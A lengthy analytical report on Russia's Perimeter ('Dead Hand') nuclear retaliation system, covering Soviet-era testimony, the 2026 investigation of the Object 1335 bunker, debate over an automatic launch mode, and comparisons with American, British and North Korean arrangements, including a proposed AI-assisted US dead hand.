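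General Varfolomei Korobushin had been a deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, responsible for their control systems. In December 1992 he said that a system was in place to launch all the remaining missiles automatically, even if an attack had destroyed every nuclear command centre and killed all the leaders. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set it off, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

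Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the head of the Central Committee department that oversaw the defence industry, gave more detail in June 1993. He said there were two ways to launch the command missiles. The central control system could order a launch directly, or a decision maker at the centre could "unblock" a lock and so hand control to automatic triggers at each command missile. Sensors would then launch the missile when they detected the light, shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear strike. According to Hines, Kataev stressed that the leaders would unblock the system only if they expected to be dead when the missiles fired.

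Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, claimed to have designed this trigger and said it "was never realized". In September 1993 he told Hines that he and his subordinates had worked out the system, including the seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that the institute's director and the party secretary responsible for military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it. Surikov said that Korobushin, a trusted adviser, had recommended the rejection. Hines and colleagues add that Akhromeev must have rejected it after September 1984, when he became chief of the General Staff.

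The fourth man, General Andrian Danilevich, had spent 26 years on the General Staff and had directed the writing of its main secret work on strategy. According to Hines's summary of his account, both superpowers explored automatic triggers, but the Soviets stopped developing theirs because they considered them too dangerous and unreliable.

Surikov's testimony is probably the strongest of the four. He was describing his own work, and engineers rarely invent stories about a customer rejecting their design. But he could not have known whether the military later adopted someone else's automatic design.

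Korobushin's account is the hardest to dismiss. He was in charge of this kind of equipment, and he spoke of every command centre being destroyed, which leaves little room for officers in a bunker to make the decision. But Hines had just asked him about Presidential Directive 59, a statement of American nuclear strategy that, according to press reports, envisaged early strikes on Soviet leaders. Korobushin answered that the directive would have been futile and described the system as proof, "somewhat spontaneously and with anger", as Hines recalls. The retired general seems to have wanted an American to understand that killing the Soviet leadership could never have worked, which gave him a reason to make the system sound unstoppable.

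Kataev's account cannot fully confirm Korobushin's, because Korobushin was interviewed in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Hines and his colleagues tried to question people separately so that they would not influence one another, but did not always succeed. For both interviews they worked from notes, not tapes, so the exact wording carries less weight than it would in a transcript.

There are other problems with Kataev's account. He was sure that the command missiles were operational by the early 1980s, but according to Khodorkovsky, Perimeter entered combat service only in January 1985, two months after the exercise that Blair described. Kataev also put the automatic triggers beside each command missile, whereas Blair described a single apparatus near Moscow that sent its order to distant missiles. Kataev's version closely resembles the design that Surikov said Akhromeev had rejected.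 Perhaps Kataev had seen that proposal and assumed that the military had gone ahead with it.

Hines asked General Iurii Kirshin, a former General Staff strategist, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would be better informed. Kirshin favoured Danilevich, because the Strategic Rocket Forces did not know the most sensitive scenarios and doctrinal questions. His answer gives only limited support to the case against an automatic trigger, because Hines had asked about first strikes and selective nuclear strikes. Korobushin may well have known more about how a launch system was wired.

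Hines concluded that Soviet engineers had probably designed the automatic trigger and possibly tested a prototype, but that it was unclear whether the military had ever fully deployed and activated it. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), which accompanied the public release of the interviews, also leaves the question open. That is a reasonable conclusion based on the interviews alone.

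### The Belyakov memorandum

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Soviet Central Committee's defence industry department, wrote an internal memorandum on how to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal "to create a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate at a moment of crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig translated the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

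Once the Soviet leaders had switched the system to automatic mode, it would retaliate against an attack without another human decision. The Americans would know in advance that killing the leaders could not prevent retaliation. The leaders would still have made one human decision, to turn the system on, and that would have amounted to authorising in advance everything that followed.

Belyakov's complaint implies that the Soviet Union had not adopted the idea, since he would have had no reason to protest that colleagues were neglecting a proposal to create a system they had already created. If Perimeter entered service in January 1985, he was writing that same year, and he still regarded a fully automatic system as something for the future. He was well placed to know, because his department oversaw the industry that would have had to build it. Kataev, who told Hines that automatic triggers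 existed, had worked in the same part of the Central Committee apparatus.

The memorandum has advantages over all the interviews. Belyakov wrote it at the time and for other Soviet officials, so neither a faulty memory nor a wish to impress Americans can explain what he said. He also favoured an automatic system, so he had no motive to understate Soviet progress towards one.

Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system never operated in this mode. That conclusion is probably right, but the passage from Belyakov supports it directly only up to 1985, the date of the complaint. Somebody might have acted on the memorandum between then and the end of the Soviet Union in late 1991.

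### Launching unless someone says stop

Soviet designers considered an even riskier arrangement while developing Perimeter. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the 2001 chapter in Podvig's book, the supreme commander could have activated the Perimeter command post at the first signs of an attack. If the post then received no order to stop within a certain period, the command missiles would have launched automatically and broadcast the order to retaliate.

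Like the procedure the Soviet Union later adopted, this would have let a leader respond to an ambiguous warning without committing to a launch. The leader would send the stop order if the alarm proved false, but if American missiles killed the leader first, nobody would send it and the retaliation would go ahead.

But a stop order might fail to get through even if the leader were alive, because a cable broke, a transmitter failed, or the post's own equipment did not accept the message. Suppose the radars mistake something harmless for a missile, the leader activates the post, and the line to it then goes down. Under the rejected plan, as the chapter describes it, the command missiles would take off even though nothing had landed. Under the adopted procedure, the reserve post would keep waiting for nuclear explosions, so a fault would usually not lead to a launch.

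Soviet planners dropped the idea of a fully automatic launch because nobody might have been able to stop the sequence once it had begun. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* states that the decision to deploy Perimeter took this risk into account. "By all indications", the chapter continues, the Soviet military never deployed the system in this form, and a human order from the central command centre or a reserve one would launch the command missiles. The chapter draws mainly on Blair and Yarynich, so it does not independently confirm their accounts. It also does not entirely rule out an automatic launch, because it suggests that the "guaranteed launch feature" may have been among the functions reserved for a specially hardened command centre.

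This earlier plan's trigger reacted to the absence of a message, while Surikov's would have reacted to explosions. Belyakov did not specify how his system would work, so he may have meant either design or another one. Soviet engineers therefore probably produced more than one automatic design, or changed a single design considerably over the years. Danilevich, Hoffman and the 2001 chapter all give danger as the reason for holding back. Officers who had spent their careers making an unauthorised launch nearly impossible may have found it hard to accept a system they might be unable to stop.

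### A radio channel and the command system around it

Podvig, who has studied these questions longer than almost anyone outside Russia, has made two statements that seem to conflict. In 2006, he told a reader on his website that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In his 2026 post on the Dead Hand, he accepted that an automatic mode was possible in the 1980s.

The statements are about different things. In 2006 he was using "Perimeter" narrowly, to mean what he called "just a communication system". Like a telephone line, such a system carries whatever order somebody puts into it and has no response of its own, automatic or otherwise.

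The command system around that channel includes the leaders, the General Staff, the explosion sensors and the reserve command post. The design of this system determines whether a decision to retaliate needs a human. Engineers could have given it an automatic mode by connecting the sensors to the reserve post so that the post issued the order by itself. The command missiles would have worked exactly as before. In his 2025 paper, Podvig uses "Dead Hand" only for that automatic arrangement and "Perimeter" for the channel. He was still making the distinction in September 2026, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

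One difference remains. In 2006 Podvig also wrote that the Soviet Union "never built" the automatic machine, a stronger claim than that nobody used it. A "possible" mode could be one that engineers knew how to build, or one that the equipment already had but the leadership never allowed anyone to use. The second case would be more worrying, because a change of orders might then have been enough to remove the officers' decision.

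Podvig infers that, because the automatic mode was never in operation, someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch, even after losing contact with the leaders. But he also writes that nobody knows how much autonomy the operators of the reserve post had. It is quite possible that an officer had to act before the command missiles could fly but had almost no discretion under standing orders.

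### How sure can anyone be?

There is good evidence that Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic system, that influential people wanted it, and that the Perimeter of the mid-1980s relied on officers instead. Yarynich, Surikov and Belyakov each support part of this account, and they had different motives. Yarynich valued the officers as a safeguard, Surikov had designed a system that would have worked without them, and Belyakov was pressing for one. The silos could clearly launch without their crews, which explains much of the confusion.

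Korobushin and Kataev still contradict this account, and nobody has shown why two men with such good access would have been wrong. Angry exaggeration and a half-remembered proposal are plausible explanations, but only guesses. The officers' role is also disputed. Blair reduced it to mechanical procedures, while Yarynich described a real chance to refuse, though both could be describing the same button.

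Much less is known about the Soviet Union's last six years. According to Khodorkovsky, Podvig has found no documentary evidence that the Soviet system ever worked in a fully automatic mode. But few documents are available, and a secret change to the equipment might not appear in them. Viktor Khalin, one of Perimeter's developers, has more recently written about an automatic mode, but he was describing the modernised Russian system. The published sources also do not include the duty officers' standing orders, which might show whether an officer was allowed to do nothing once his checklist was complete.

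## What is known about the system today?

Russian officers have confirmed more than once since 1991 that Perimeter still works. They have said far less about whether a person would have to send its launch order.

The clearest confirmation came from Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces since 2010. In December 2011 he told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He said that if Russia had to retaliate and could not get the launch order through to some of its launchers, Perimeter's missiles could transmit it. "Combat duty" sounds more alarming in English than in Russian, where it means that crews staff the equipment and keep it ready. Karakayev described the radio channel but did not mention the explosion sensors or the officers at the reserve command post, so his answer does not settle whether the system can launch automatically.

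In November 2018, Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had headed the Rocket Forces' main staff in the 1990s, told the weekly Zvezda that Perimeter was working and that Russia had even improved it, though he did not say how. He complained that by the time the system acted, Russia could fire only the missiles that had survived the first strike. The United States had just announced that it would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and Yesin was worried about new American missiles in Europe.

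In November 2020 Vladimir Putin told a meeting of defence officials that Russia was creating an exceptionally well-protected command post for its strategic nuclear forces. He did not name the site.

On 31 July 2025, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump over the war in Ukraine, Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, taunted Trump with Perimeter's Western nickname, advising him to remember how dangerous the "nonexistent" Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down, saying that American submarines were always on duty and that everyone should be careful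 with nuclear rhetoric. Medvedev's post contains no information about how the system works, but it was a public reference to a system that Soviet leaders had hidden even from their own arms negotiators.

### The purchases for Object 1335

Much more detail emerged on 26 September 2026. The Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded, published a joint investigation of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The Russian military calls the bunker Object 1335.

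Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes how reporters copied more than two million documents from Russia's public database of military purchases over many months in 2024. They used computer scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, while the authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access. The documents included hundreds of blueprints of missile bases. The Insider gives a total of about 2.5 million documents and public records, with procurement files going back to 2011. The reporters also used satellite images, photographs that Russian soldiers had posted, and interviews with former soldiers from the base.

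The investigators found that the Defence Ministry began placing thousands of separate orders for Object 1335 in 2018. By 2024 it had bought about 20,000 metric tons of steel and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the concrete would cover at least 150,000 square metres, or roughly twenty football pitches. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. The Insider reported that in 2020 alone, contractors used 361.4 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fittings, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. The investigators counted at least 24 underground chambers in the documents and put the main and emergency exits about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line.

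The orders also included rock-drilling machines, earthquake-resistant air conditioning, and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. The satellite images show large heaps of excavated rock, which contractors could not have faked, although they may have padded some of the orders. The Defence Ministry clearly enlarged a deep bunker and equipped it so that people could keep working there after an attack.

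Purchases of this kind reveal very little about how a launch order would leave the mountain. The purchase of 361 kilometres of cable, for example, does not show whether a particular circuit ends at an officer's desk or at a transmitter. The ministry would almost certainly have bought the launch-control electronics under secret contracts that would not appear in a public database. The Sunday Times acknowledged that it could not confirm the exact purpose of some parts of the site, according to *The Times: Россия вновь активировала ядерный объект «Мертвая рука»* (2026), a summary of the story by the Russian business outlet BFM.ru.

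The investigators therefore relied on other evidence to connect the bunker with Perimeter, chiefly articles that Russian officers had published themselves.

### Did Russia reactivate anything?

The most informative of those officers is Viktor Khalin, a retired major general. He helped create Perimeter in the 1970s and led its modernisation from 2005 to 2010, according to The Moscow Times' *Для Путина на Урале построили «бункер Судного дня» на случай ядерной войны* (2026). A Colonel Y. Andreyev added a date in a 2025 publication. The Dossier Center also found a photograph of a poster showing the history of military unit 20003, which operates the bunker, and Podvig published a translation of it. Together they give this chronology:

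| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | Soviet designers propose a command post of "absolute" protection, show that deeply buried antennas are feasible and begin looking for a site. | Unit poster, in Podvig |
| 1981 | Engineers draw up proposals for a backup central command post of the Rocket Forces, code-named Grot ("grotto"). Measurements confirm that radio waves pass through the mountain's rock. | Unit poster, in Podvig |
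| 1982 | Construction of Object 1335 begins. | Unit poster, in Podvig |
| January 1985 | Perimeter enters combat service. | Khodorkovsky |
| May 2005 | Putin signs a secret decree on building a new control component for Perimeter. | Khalin, in The Moscow Times |
| By 2010 | The developers test the new system and send it to the bunker. | Khalin, in The Moscow Times |
| 2018–2024 | The Defence Ministry buys large quantities of building materials for the site. | Danwatch |
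| 2022 | Work is under way to place Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. | Khalin, in The Insider |
| 2023 | The facility goes on combat duty after years of trial operation. | Andreyev, in The Insider |

Danwatch describes all this as a reactivation and writes that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. The Sunday Times similarly wrote that Putin had resumed a Cold War programme from inside the mountain, according to the Ukrainian translation quoted in InternetUA's *Глибоко під Уралом ховають "Мертву руку"* (2026).

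Podvig rejects this reading. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He accepts that Russia has recently completed a significant upgrade, which probably expanded what the bunker can do, but he sees no sign that its function or the basic principles of Russian command and control have changed. The poster supports him, because its entry for 1982 describes construction work that "continues to the present day". Object 1335 is also only one of many reserve command posts, some of them airborne, so even a long closure of the bunker would not have shut down the whole system.

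Podvig is very probably right, because Karakayev said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. Andreyev's date of 2023 can therefore hardly be the year the system resumed operation, and must refer to the new equipment or the enlarged bunker. Not all Western analysts thought the site was dormant either. Blair wrote in 2003 that Kosvinsky was a critical link in Russia's Dead Hand network.

The end of the chronology is still a little odd. If Khalin's new control component reached the mountain around 2010, it took some thirteen years to enter full service. Perhaps it had to wait for the chambers, since the heaviest construction came only in 2020 and 2021. It is also unclear how the facility could have had "years" of trial operation by 2023 if the automation system was only approaching experimental combat duty in 2022. The Russian military often treats trial operation and experimental combat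 duty as separate stages, and if it did so here, that would remove most of the contradiction.

Russia has also been renewing the command missiles. Khodorkovsky writes that the military planned to receive Sirena-M, a new model based on the Yars intercontinental missile, by 2025. He does not say whether it arrived.

Analysts also disagree about why Russia spent so much on the mountain. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on nuclear weapons, thinks Moscow is worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy, connects the protection of the site with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. The United States first dropped such bombs on Iran in June 2025, after the purchases the investigators documented, so that attack cannot have prompted them. But the bombs are older, and Russian planners would have known about them. Podvig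 sees no "paranoia" in the Kremlin and no need for a special explanation, because any nuclear power wants a command system that can survive an attack.

### "Automated" and "automatic"

Most importantly, Khalin wrote that with the modernised system, Russia's leaders now had the means for «реализации возмездия как в автоматизированном, так и в автоматическом режиме», or "carrying out retribution in both automated and automatic mode".

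A Russian engineer would not normally treat the two adjectives as synonyms. *Avtomatizirovannyi* (автоматизированный), "automated", describes a process in which machines help people do their work. A Soviet state standard of 1990 defines an automated system as one made up of staff and the equipment that automates what they do. *Avtomaticheskii* (автоматический), "automatic", describes a process that runs without people. The distinction is looser in English. Podvig, writing in English, describes a system that needs "no further human input" as working in "an automated mode", and a few lines later calls the same thing "automatic". Anyone reading about Khalin's claim in translation may therefore need to check which word he used. *Vozmezdie* (возмездие) suggests just punishment and is stronger than the usual military phrase for a retaliatory strike.

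Khalin was writing about retaliation as a whole, and he led development of the component that controls the system, so he probably did not mean only the silos, where missiles have launched without their crews since Soviet times. In 2026, according to The Insider, he wrote again that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". This most naturally means that the equipment in the mountain can send the launch order by itself once the leaders have switched it to that mode and the conditions are met.

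He should know the design, but his direct responsibility ended in 2010, and he may not know how the Rocket Forces configured the equipment they accepted in 2023. Like Yarynich, he was describing a system he had helped build, and a reader in Washington who believed him would have one more reason not to attempt a decapitating strike.

According to Khodorkovsky, Khalin published his articles in *Veteran-Raketchik* ("Veteran Missileman"), a quarterly newspaper that is close to the Rocket Forces but is not their official publication. The spring 2022 issue on the website rvsn.info (2022) opens with a signed greeting from Karakayev, and the first issue of 2026, also on rvsn.info (2026), contains many pages of Defence Ministry press releases. Military officers presumably read the newspaper, and apparently nobody stopped Khalin, a retired general, from writing there about one of the most secret sites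 in the country. Neither the ministry nor the Kremlin has adopted his statements.

Khodorkovsky takes those words as a warning. He writes that the officer in the bunker was the Soviet system's last safeguard against a mistaken nuclear strike, because a person "can hesitate, question the information and check it again". He adds that the leadership would first have to switch the system to automatic mode. The Moscow Times draws the same contrast with the Soviet Perimeter.

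Podvig answers that the automatic option already existed in the 1980s. He also doubts that it makes much difference at a reserve command post, because the officer there would turn a key in response to a red light that could just as well be wired to the lock.

Both sides overstate their case a little. Khodorkovsky describes the officers as a safeguard that Russia can now do without, but Khalin wrote that the system works in both modes, so the officers may well still be at their posts and the automatic mode may never be used. Podvig's claim that the automatic capability is old is harder to support than his claim that the system was never shut down. The Soviet document he cites, the Belyakov memorandum, shows that some officials wanted an automatic mode but not that the equipment of the time had one.

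Khalin, a developer, has now said in print that today's system can retaliate without a new human decision. If he is right, the modernised equipment may have a capability that the Soviet Union considered but did not build, or it may have kept one that nobody had publicly acknowledged. Nobody has said under what orders the leaders would switch the system to that mode, or whether they have ever done so in an exercise.

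### The reaction in Russia

Russian state media covered the investigation and reported the modernisation of Perimeter as fact. On 27 September the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta ran a report by Marina Esina (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* ("Russia has modernised the Perimeter retaliatory nuclear strike system"). She quoted Lewis and Røseth without contradicting them, and added that the system had been on combat duty since 1985 and was doing its job, since nobody was even thinking of a nuclear attack on Russia. The history magazine Rodina carried the story the next day, in *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур "Периметр"* (2026).

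Military commentators have discussed Perimeter on Russian state television's website. One of them, Kazakov, said that Russia had never switched the system off, which is also Podvig's view. Another, Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok, told Elizaveta Tyulyubaeva (2026), in *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"*, that an enemy could never escape retaliation by paralysing the Russian leadership. He said Perimeter would set Russia's strategic forces in motion if contact with the leaders was lost and the enemy had already carried out a series of nuclear strikes. He did not mention the officers at the reserve post, but he was delivering a warning and had little reason to discuss them.

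Arbatov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, was more sceptical. He told BFM.ru that foreign press reports about the secret system are mostly conjecture. That is a fair description of the reports about the bunker's internal workings, but less so of the details about the steel and cable, which come from the Russian government's own purchasing records.

Neither Esina nor Tyulyubaeva quotes the Kremlin or the Defence Ministry, and officials do not seem to have confirmed or denied the investigation by early December 2026. The ministry's standard statement, which also appears in the 2022 issue of *Veteran-Raketchik*, is that the Rocket Forces carry out their tasks on the order of the president, but this does not cover a war in which the president is already dead.

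### Is there any machine learning in it?

Esina's article is also the only source that mentions artificial intelligence. She writes that an autonomous control system decides whether to launch the command missiles, and calls it a complex software package "based on artificial intelligence" that processes data from early-warning radars and from seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. This looks like an admission because it appeared in the government's own newspaper.

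It is poor evidence, however. Esina gives no source. She also says the present system has a timer mode, which closely resembles the launch-unless-stopped design Soviet planners abandoned, and she quotes a developer named "Vladimir Yarynin", who appears to be Valery Yarynich. She most likely assembled the technical passage from older popular articles and used "artificial intelligence" loosely for any software that weighs several signals.

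No other published source on the modernised system describes machine learning in it. Khalin describes an automatic mode, but this needs only fixed rules, which 1980s electronics could already handle. Khalin's team had also finished testing the core equipment by 2010, before the advances in neural networks that began around 2012, so that equipment is unlikely to use machine learning. The Rocket Forces could have added newer software since then, in the bunker or in the early-warning system that supplies it with data, and the purchasing records would not show it.

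## Do other nuclear states have arrangements like it?

The United States, the United Kingdom and North Korea have also made plans to retaliate if their leaders are killed, and enough official material is public to compare those plans with Perimeter.

A leader who expects to be an early target can delegate the decision to somebody else, decide in advance and leave instructions for others to follow, or let a machine carry out the launch. Real arrangements often mix these methods. In Perimeter, for example, the reserve command post relies on delegated authority and the silos rely on machines.

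### American command missiles

The United States had command missiles more than twenty years before Perimeter entered service. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, issued a requirement for them in September 1961. It had three launch sites working in Nebraska by July 1963, using small rockets as a stopgap. In late 1967 it moved the system to Minuteman II intercontinental missiles in Missouri. Air Force accounts differ on how many missiles were converted. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* gives six, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* gives ten.

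Each missile carried two radio transmitters in place of a warhead. The payload separated at the top of its flight and broadcast a pre-recorded, coded attack order for up to 30 minutes to every unit within line of sight. In a 1974 test, Pacific Command received the message clearly for 22 minutes (The War Zone, *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left*).

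ERCS broadcast automatically, but people ordered its use and received its messages. Only the president can order nuclear use, and the order then goes out through the military's national command centre, according to The War Zone's *America's Cold War Doomsday Satellite*. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025) explains that the Air Force would use ERCS only after receiving a valid launch order. The broadcast went to bombers and to the launch control centres where missile crews worked. None of these accounts mentions sensors that could launch a command missile by themselves. ERCS was therefore a radio channel, which is also how Podvig describes Perimeter in the narrow sense. The Air Force shut it down in 1991, after secure communications satellites made it unnecessary.

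ERCS was a backup for airborne command posts as well as for ground stations. The United States now has four E-4B command aircraft, one always on standby, and 16 E-6 Mercury aircraft that communicate with submarines, according to *Insurance against apocalypse*, an article in the Belarusian state newspaper The Minsk Times. Officers aboard the E-6 can also launch Minuteman missiles by remote control. An American missile can therefore leave its silo without action by its own crew, as a Russian one can, but someone in the aircraft has to launch it.

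### Eisenhower's instructions

The rockets and aircraft would not help if everyone entitled to give the order was dead or out of reach. To deal with that problem, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the military in May 1957 to draft instructions for using nuclear weapons without his approval in an emergency, and he approved the instructions in late 1959. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (National Security Archive, 1998) made public the first documents on this delegation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published most of the text of the instructions.

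The authority went to a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons if the United States or large American forces abroad came under major attack, nuclear or conventional, and there was no time or no way to reach the president. Burr points out that if the Soviet bloc had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional forces, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

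Some of the separate instructions to individual commanders are also public, with large gaps. Under the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the head of Strategic Air Command could act on his instructions only if the attack had been authenticated by procedures the president had approved and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that they, unlike ballistic missiles, might be recalled before they reached their targets.

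Eisenhower permitted his commanders to use nuclear weapons but did not order them to, so they would have had to judge the situation themselves. They also held this authority at all times. Officers at a Soviet reserve post had none until the preliminary command arrived, so a surprise attack that killed the leaders before they sent it would have left those officers without authority to launch, while the American commanders would still have had theirs. Eisenhower knew that his arrangement increased the risk of a mistake in peacetime. He repeatedly tightened the drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he objected that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

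The United States kept this delegation as secret as the Soviet Union later kept Perimeter, although partly for a different reason. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict the weapons or even expel American forces. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have continued the instructions, and unnamed sources told the newspaper in 1998 that some elements still existed. It is not publicly known whether any president has delegated such authority since then.

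### Letters to submarine captains

Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines, saying what to do if a strike destroys the government. One of the submarines is always on patrol. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the defence ministry's senior policy officer for this command system, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that only the prime minister can order a launch, though in a crisis he or she may name deputies who would take over the decision. The letters apply if the deputies are dead too, or if the links for sending an order are in doubt.

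A captain who suspects this must complete a long series of checks, which the government has not published, before opening the letter. One popular story is that the captain listens for BBC Radio 4, but Gower does not mention it.

Britain's submarine missiles have no permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. Gower infers from the last-resort policy that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch against a wide range of adversaries. The crew could therefore fire without receiving anything from London. Soviet missile crews could not, because they needed codes from higher command.

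Only the prime minister who wrote the letter knows its contents. According to Forces News, it can tell the submarine's captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. UK Defence Journal traces this list to a 2008 BBC radio documentary, *The Human Button*. The defence ministry said in July 2026 it held no information on the options, as Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. The Cabinet Office administers the letters, and the government does not keep old ones.

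If the list is right, a British letter can contain an advance decision, leave the decision to the captain, or forbid retaliation. An enemy cannot know whether the letter forbids retaliation, and Gower argues that this uncertainty is enough to deter.

The captain and crew still have to carry out the instruction, and they might not. Robert Forsyth, who was second-in-command of a Polaris missile submarine during the Cold War, wrote in a comment on Gower's paper that he and his captain had privately agreed not to fire without positive indications that Britain was under attack. Gower replied that this was insubordination and had left "a gaping hole in UK and NATO security". They were arguing about ordinary firing orders rather than the letters. In either case, a crew that can stop a mistaken launch can also weaken a deterrent that depends on certain retaliation.

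### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea has come closest to putting a dead hand into law. Its law on nuclear forces, adopted on 8 September 2022, provides that if an attack places the nuclear command system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The clause is meant to persuade South Korea and the United States that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent a nuclear response, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

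This condition is much looser than Perimeter's. It requires neither a nuclear explosion nor a loss of contact with the leader, so a conventional missile strike on a command bunker might meet it. The law does not define "danger" or specify who would decide whether it existed.

Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means here. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) interprets it as a pre-recorded or pre-programmed order that Kim would give his commanders if he feared an imminent attack, and that they would carry out without reviewing it. In support, the article cites another clause, under which a command organisation appointed by Kim assists him "in the whole course" from decision to execution. That clause suggests that people are involved in the launch process, although it is unclear how their role fits with an automatic strike.

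Lee Sangkyu, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, takes the word more literally. He argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that reading the clause as delegation may go too far, and that the arrangement is probably similar to Perimeter. But he also thinks North Korea will probably try to build such a system in the long term, which implies that it did not have one in 2022. He describes its early-warning system as weak. Without reliable sensors, an automatic system could not reliably detect an attack, so for now the strike very probably depends on officers carrying out a plan.

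North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and South Korea released the text in May. According to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority over their use to a state nuclear command body. The article contains no order for an automatic strike if he is assassinated. Fox News reported that the new constitution required one, but the words it quoted are from the 2022 law.

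It is unclear how much Article 89 changed. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) suggests that it only made public a delegation that had probably existed for years. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the delegation as new and says that North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear command. The published wording supports the institute's reading, because in 2022 the command organisation's only role was to assist Kim. North Korea's secret war plans may have gone further than the published wording.

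### A proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States should consider building its own automated system. They warned that hypersonic and stealthy missiles might leave a president six minutes or less to decide. The remedies they listed included forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate later, the solution Soviet planners had chosen around 1970. They also proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this system would go well beyond Perimeter because it would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat.

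*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gives the details. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up warning and suggest the option closest to that earlier choice. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis after notifying the adversary, it would match the incoming attack to an option and authorise the launch. Belyakov had described a very similar plan in 1985, including the notification, but his was for a retaliatory strike, while the proposed American system would launch on warning.

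That difference makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Lowther and McGiffin answer that several algorithms of different design would have to agree, and that a person would step in if they disagreed. This would catch many errors, but not one that all the algorithms shared. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to test them on, either.

In *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) wrote that the proposal would give AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reject that description because the president would have chosen every response beforehand. They also quote Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who favoured a more cautious use of AI in nuclear command. Reiner and Wehsener wanted people to debate the technical advantages and drawbacks, and were impatient with critics who just called the idea crazy and with vague calls for an automated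 response system.

### Who decides, and who acts

The table compares these arrangements with Perimeter's two modes. The entry for the automatic mode relies on Khalin's claim about the modernised system.

| Arrangement | Who decides to retaliate? | When? | On what conditions? | Must a person act at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, automated mode | Officers at a reserve post, using authority from the leaders | After the attack lands | Preliminary command sent, nuclear explosions confirmed, no contact with the leaders or General Staff | Yes at the reserve post, no at the silos |
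| Perimeter, automatic mode | The leaders, by switching it on | Before the launch conditions are met | Not published, perhaps the same | No, at least for missiles in silos |
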